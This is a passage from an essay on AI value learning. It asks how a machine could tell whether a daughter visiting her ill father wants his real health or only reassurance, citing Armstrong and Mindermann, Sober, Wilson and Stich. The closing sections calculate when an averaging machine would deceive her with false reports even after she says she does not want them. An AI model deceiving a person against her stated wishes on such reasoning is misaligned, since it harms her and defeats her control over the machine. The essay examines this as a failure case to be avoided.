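| She visits on Sundays whatever she wants | Nothing |
| She takes whatever pays most at once | To do exactly what she does, for its own sake |

Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity disappears once the learner has seen enough environments. The ambiguity between wanting experiences and wanting real outcomes can remain even then, because a woman who wants the opposite of what the sensible daughter wants, and always chooses the option that is worst by her own lights, would behave like the daughter in every environment.

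Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor favours some of the absurd explanations instead of ruling them out. A planner and a reward function together generate the person's behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than its shortest description. The explanation that the woman does all this and wants nothing is barely longer than that description. The explanation that she wants her father ill is longer than the one that she wants him well by only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function.

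A realistic account would have to be longer, because it would need to cover, for instance, how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. That it would be longer is a conjecture, since nobody can write the realistic account down and measure it. Occam's razor still doesn't settle the matter if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

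The modest assumption that people mostly choose what they want would rule out the absurd explanations. But both hypotheses about the daughter would remain, because a sensible planner would act the same way on ordinary Sundays under either one.

The company's offer of false reassurance raises a milder form of the same problem. If she refuses it, she may be a rational chooser who values outcomes, or she may value only experience but dislike change enough to outweigh the 0.3 she would gain. The same two explanations fit someone who refuses a simulated life, and one refusal can't show which is right.

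An earlier example seemed to deal with this by adding a second test, in which the daughter also arranged care that would begin after her death. It worked only on the assumption that dislike of change would push her towards inaction both times. That assumption about her planner is reasonable, but observation alone can't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs about which wants are likely, and what counts as roughly rational, *normative assumptions*. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

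Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection, think from his confidence that he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by losing.

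Alice makes the same call either way, but she calculates differently. One version of her estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win. The other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if she will probably lose. Similarly, a neuroscientist might ask whether the daughter's brain is working out her father's health or her own relief as she picks up the car keys. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this method fails unless the neuroscientist already knows which brain activity represents which.

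### Whether evolution would have made people care directly

Evolution might supply a normative assumption about what people want. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely selfish motives. Stich (2006) sets out their argument in detail and rejects it in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*.

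Parents who neglected their children risked having no grandchildren, so natural selection presumably shaped the desire to look after one's children. It could have made parents want their children to do well. Or it could have made them want only pleasure and freedom from pain, and feel bad whenever a child was in trouble. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that the first design was harder to evolve or took more energy to run, and they thought it was more reliable.

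They argue in part that the link from belief to pain will sometimes fail, and that it must also produce the right amount of pain. Worry about a child has to outweigh the pleasure of ice cream or a massage. Stich replies that fear has the same weaknesses. The sight of a tiger has to cause much more fear than the thought of a stubbed toe, and natural selection produced this difference without replacing fear with a plain desire to avoid danger.

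Sober and Wilson also argued that two motives are more reliable than one. If love and discomfort each made a parent act 90% of the time, independently, the parent would act 99% of the time. Stich answers that a backup system has drawbacks and that natural selection often doesn't produce one. People have no second heart, for example, to take over when the first is damaged.

Their best argument concerns learning. A parent who helps her child only to feel better must believe that helping will make her feel better. After a night up with a sick baby she may feel much worse, which is evidence against that belief. If she learns from it, she will help less next time. A parent who simply wants the baby to be well doesn't need that belief, so feeling worse gives her no reason to help less.

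Stich calls this a powerful argument but thinks it overlooks mental states that work like beliefs yet hardly respond to evidence. The grammar rules a speaker follows are one example, since people can have quite mistaken theories of grammar and go on speaking as before. If "helping my child will make me feel better" is such a state, the pleasure-seeking parent is as reliable as the loving one. Stich claims only that the evolutionary argument can't rule this out, not that parents are like this.

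This reply is awkward for Sober and Wilson because of their earlier argument about experiments such as Batson's. *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (Brunero 2002) recounts their argument that such experiments could not prove altruism, since someone can always invent an internal reward to explain the help. A fixed belief about feeling better allows the same kind of explanation in the evolutionary argument.

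In the past, too, people rarely had to choose between a real outcome and the mere experience of it. Before anyone could fake a message, a mother who wanted only to believe that her child was safe would usually have had to keep the child safe. She could instead have walked out of earshot, but mothers who found that comforting would have left fewer descendants. Selection would therefore have tended to favour wanting the child to be safe, or at least a strong dread of not knowing. Flawless fake video calls did not exist, so there was no similar selection for how people respond to them.

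The argument is even weaker for the daughter, because keeping an elderly father alive does much less for the survival of her genes than keeping a child alive. She may have learned to care about him from her family and culture. *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (Stich, 2016) raises a broader doubt about whether evolution is the right place to look for an explanation.

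### Why a brain that learns from reward might refuse it

Some researchers think of the human brain as a reinforcement learner, which builds its desires from rewards during a person's life. On that view, it may seem odd that people turn down Nozick's machine, which would supply more reward than anything else.

The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains how this could happen by describing a woman who plans and acts on her desires, and a demon in her head who edits them. The demon sees the reward signal but understands nothing about the world. When something turns out better than she expected, the demon makes whatever she was thinking about more desirable to her. She therefore comes to want food, friendship and other things that came with reward in the past, and she may or may not come to want the reward itself.

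The order in which a person learns about things can affect what she comes to desire. Suppose a child expects a reward of 0 from her first sweet but gets 1. The demon makes sweets more desirable until she expects 1. Years later she learns that sweets work by causing certain signals in her brain. Those signals predict the reward just as well, but no error remains to correct, so the demon does not make them more desirable. The essay also suggests that credit may go mainly to whatever comes just before a reward, which again favours the sweet.

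The essay concludes that almost everyone has a weak drive to wirehead, in that they would like more reward, all else being equal, but that almost nobody cares about reward alone. One of its considerations counts against this conclusion, because the brain may be biased towards simple sensory patterns and against abstract ideas. In the daughter's case, that bias would favour her father's smile over his health.

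Some researchers disagree, arguing that a good enough planner would foresee its own rewards and aim for them. They think people refuse the machine because they weigh future rewards badly. For example, a person might picture her family grieving so vividly that the image outweighs decades of pleasure. Critics reply that very capable people still refuse after long thought. Others think that learning within one lifetime can't explain the refusals and that evolution must have built in a concern for real outcomes, which returns the debate to Sober and Wilson.

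The demon story rebuts one quick argument for experience-based reward, that people must want only reward because reward trained them. But it doesn't show what the daughter wants, because her father's health, his smile and her own relief occurred together throughout her childhood, and the demon could have attached her desire to any of them.

A machine also could not find out what she wants by letting her sample the false reassurance, because the sample could change what she wants. If it felt good and she remembered it, the demon would make the next one more appealing, as a first dose of an addictive drug can.

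### Asking the daughter

The daughter could also say that she wants her father to be well, and that just believing he is well isn't enough for her. A designer could adopt the normative assumption that people's statements about their own wants are mostly true.

Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Slovic and Tversky asked participants which choice was rational in a puzzle about risk, then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. People's answers therefore depend partly on who asks and how. A careful interviewer can reduce this effect by varying the order of the questions and presenting both sides.

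Better interviewing won't help if the daughter would sincerely give the same answer on both hypotheses. According to *The Pointers Problem*, the things people value are variables in their own model of the world, but feel to them like real things. When the daughter worries, she thinks about her father rather than her belief about him, and she could do so even if relief were all that kept her visiting. The fixed beliefs that Stich describes are also typically hidden from introspection, so a daughter driven by one could honestly say that she was not after relief.

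Suppose the probability that she would say she wants him to be well is 0.95 under the outcome-based hypothesis and 0.8 under the experience-based one. Her saying so multiplies the odds of the outcome-based hypothesis by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, which raises a learner's confidence in it from 50% to 54%. If she said she only wanted to feel reassured, the odds would shift by a factor of four toward the experience-based hypothesis, because someone who cares about outcomes would rarely say that.

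More specific questions should do better. An interviewer could describe the company's false reports and ask whether she would sign up. But she would be predicting her own choice, so dislike of change and the wish to seem a good daughter could distort her answer just as they distort the choice.

### What a want refers to

*The Pointers Problem* gives the outcome-based hypothesis a more exact form. Let X be the father's health as it figures in the daughter's model of the world. She never observes X directly, only reports and appearances. She chooses the action a that maximises

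E[u(X) | a],

the value she expects given that action. Her estimate of X guides her choice, but u depends on X itself, and the estimate may be wrong.

Even a perfect reasoner's behaviour depends only on her estimates, so it can't show how she values the errors in them. She may also care whether a stranger on another continent is happy, but if she can't affect the stranger, none of her choices will reveal it. The evidence that people's wants have this form comes mostly from the essay's author describing their own wants. That is also testimony, so it can't serve as an independent check on the daughter's.

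The essay also gives an example of an AI using a poor method to ask people what they want. The AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and has them rank the pictures. In one world there is a genocide in an obscure country, but few of the pictures show it. People rank that world as highly as the others unless they notice mass graves in a news report, in which case they rank it low. The AI may conclude that people accept genocide as long as it stays out of the news.

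If a machine shows the daughter a photograph of her father smiling and asks whether she likes this future, she will say yes whether she wants an experience or a real outcome. To find out which she wants, the machine has to tell her what the photograph leaves out. Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures helps only if they can foresee the results, and someone from before modern science couldn't have judged a plan involving genetic engineering.

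A learner could also draw on her other wants. Nobody needs to watch a stranger flee from a scorpion, de Font-Reaulx observes, to know that the stranger doesn't want one in the bedroom. A scorpion threatens health, and almost everyone wants to be healthy. In this account a person's wants support one another, and the total value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the difference it makes to the expected value of some other outcome x.

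Let o be the outcome that the father is well, and x the daughter's belief that he is. In an ordinary week, when her news is perfect, V(o) is 1 under both hypotheses. Under the outcome-based hypothesis, all of that value comes from r(o). Under the experience-based hypothesis, r(o) is 0, and his health has value only because it makes her belief certain rather than impossible, an impact of 1 − 0 = 1. With the company's reports, she would believe he was well whether or not he was, so the impact falls to 1 − 1 = 0 and, under the experience-based hypothesis, his health has no value to her.

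De Font-Reaulx complains that standard inverse reinforcement learning recovers only the total V and wrongly treats it as the basic reward. A learner that separated the basic reward from the rest of V could at least identify what information it lacked. It could then examine her other choices. If she has turned down comforting falsehoods about her work and her own health, she will probably turn them down about her father. This is evidence, but not strong evidence, since someone may want the truth about her work and comfort about a dying parent.

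Some wants also rest on mistakes. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they wrongly believe that smoking is harmless, and leaves the question open. The daughter might accept the false reports because she thinks nothing can be done for her father. Before acting on that want, a machine could tell her about the pills.

### Acting without knowing

None of these grounds brings a careful learner close to certainty, and it may have to act anyway. Let q be the probability it gives to the outcome-based hypothesis. False reassurance is worth 0.5 if that hypothesis is true and 1 if the other is, so on average it is worth

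0.5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q.

A visit is worth 0.7 either way. A machine that maximises the average will therefore deceive her whenever q is below 0.6. At even odds the deception wins by 0.75 to 0.7. (The two hypotheses share a scale here because the drive costs her 0.2 on both.)

A more powerful machine would have to be even more certain before it left her alone. Suppose it could produce bliss worth 10 on the experience-based hypothesis, while her father did no better than if she had stayed at home. It would then deceive her unless q was above about 0.98. Armstrong and Mindermann warn more generally that a machine may act on an unlikely reward function because that function is so easy to satisfy, a danger they compare to Pascal's wager.

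It could ask her first. If she always answered correctly, the machine would choose the visit when she cared about outcomes and the reports when she cared about experience, for an average of 1 − 0.3q. Take off 0.05 for the trouble and worry of being asked, and at even odds the choices compare like this:

| What the machine does | Value if she wants the outcome | Value if she wants the experience | Average |
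|---|---|---|---|
| Sends false reports | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Leaves her to visit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Asks, and gets a correct answer | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Asking looks best only because her answer is assumed to be correct. If her answers were less informative, as described earlier, saying that she wants her father to be well would raise q from 0.5 to 0.54. That is still below 0.6, so the machine would deceive her even after asking her and being told that she did not want mere reassurance.

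Few people would accept a machine like that. One reason, which the calculation leaves out, is that people who care about outcomes may also want others not to deceive them against their stated wishes. If she valued that at just over 0.05, about a quarter of the cost of the drive, the machine would do better to take her at her word. A designer could also treat her refusal as binding, whatever it shows about her wants. But then a woman who would be happier with the reports, but can't bring herself to say so, would never get them.

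A stricter designer could limit the machine to actions that are good on both hypotheses, and it would then leave her to visit. If she wanted only the experience, she would get 0.3 a week less than with the reports. Cautious designers might still disagree about the rule. The visit has the better worst case, 0.7 against 0.5. But a wrong choice could lose her up to 0.3 with the visit and only 0.2 with the reports, so a designer who wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would choose the deceptive reports.

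The rule also depends on what "good" means. If it means no worse than what she would otherwise do, the false reports fail the rule, because she would otherwise visit. If she were too ill to drive, she would otherwise stay at home, which is worth 0.5 on both hypotheses. The reports would then do no harm on the outcome-based hypothesis, so they would pass unless the machine counted the lie itself as a harm.

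The list of hypotheses has to stay short, and only a normative assumption can shorten it. If the list includes the daughter who wants her father ill and always picks the worst option, a visit is no longer good on every hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if a machine rules out no reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

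The restriction sacrifices less value when the machine can find better honest options. Suppose it hired a reliable carer to take the father his pills for half the cost of the drive. That would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on both hypotheses, and even a machine that maximised the average would deceive her only if q were below 0.4.
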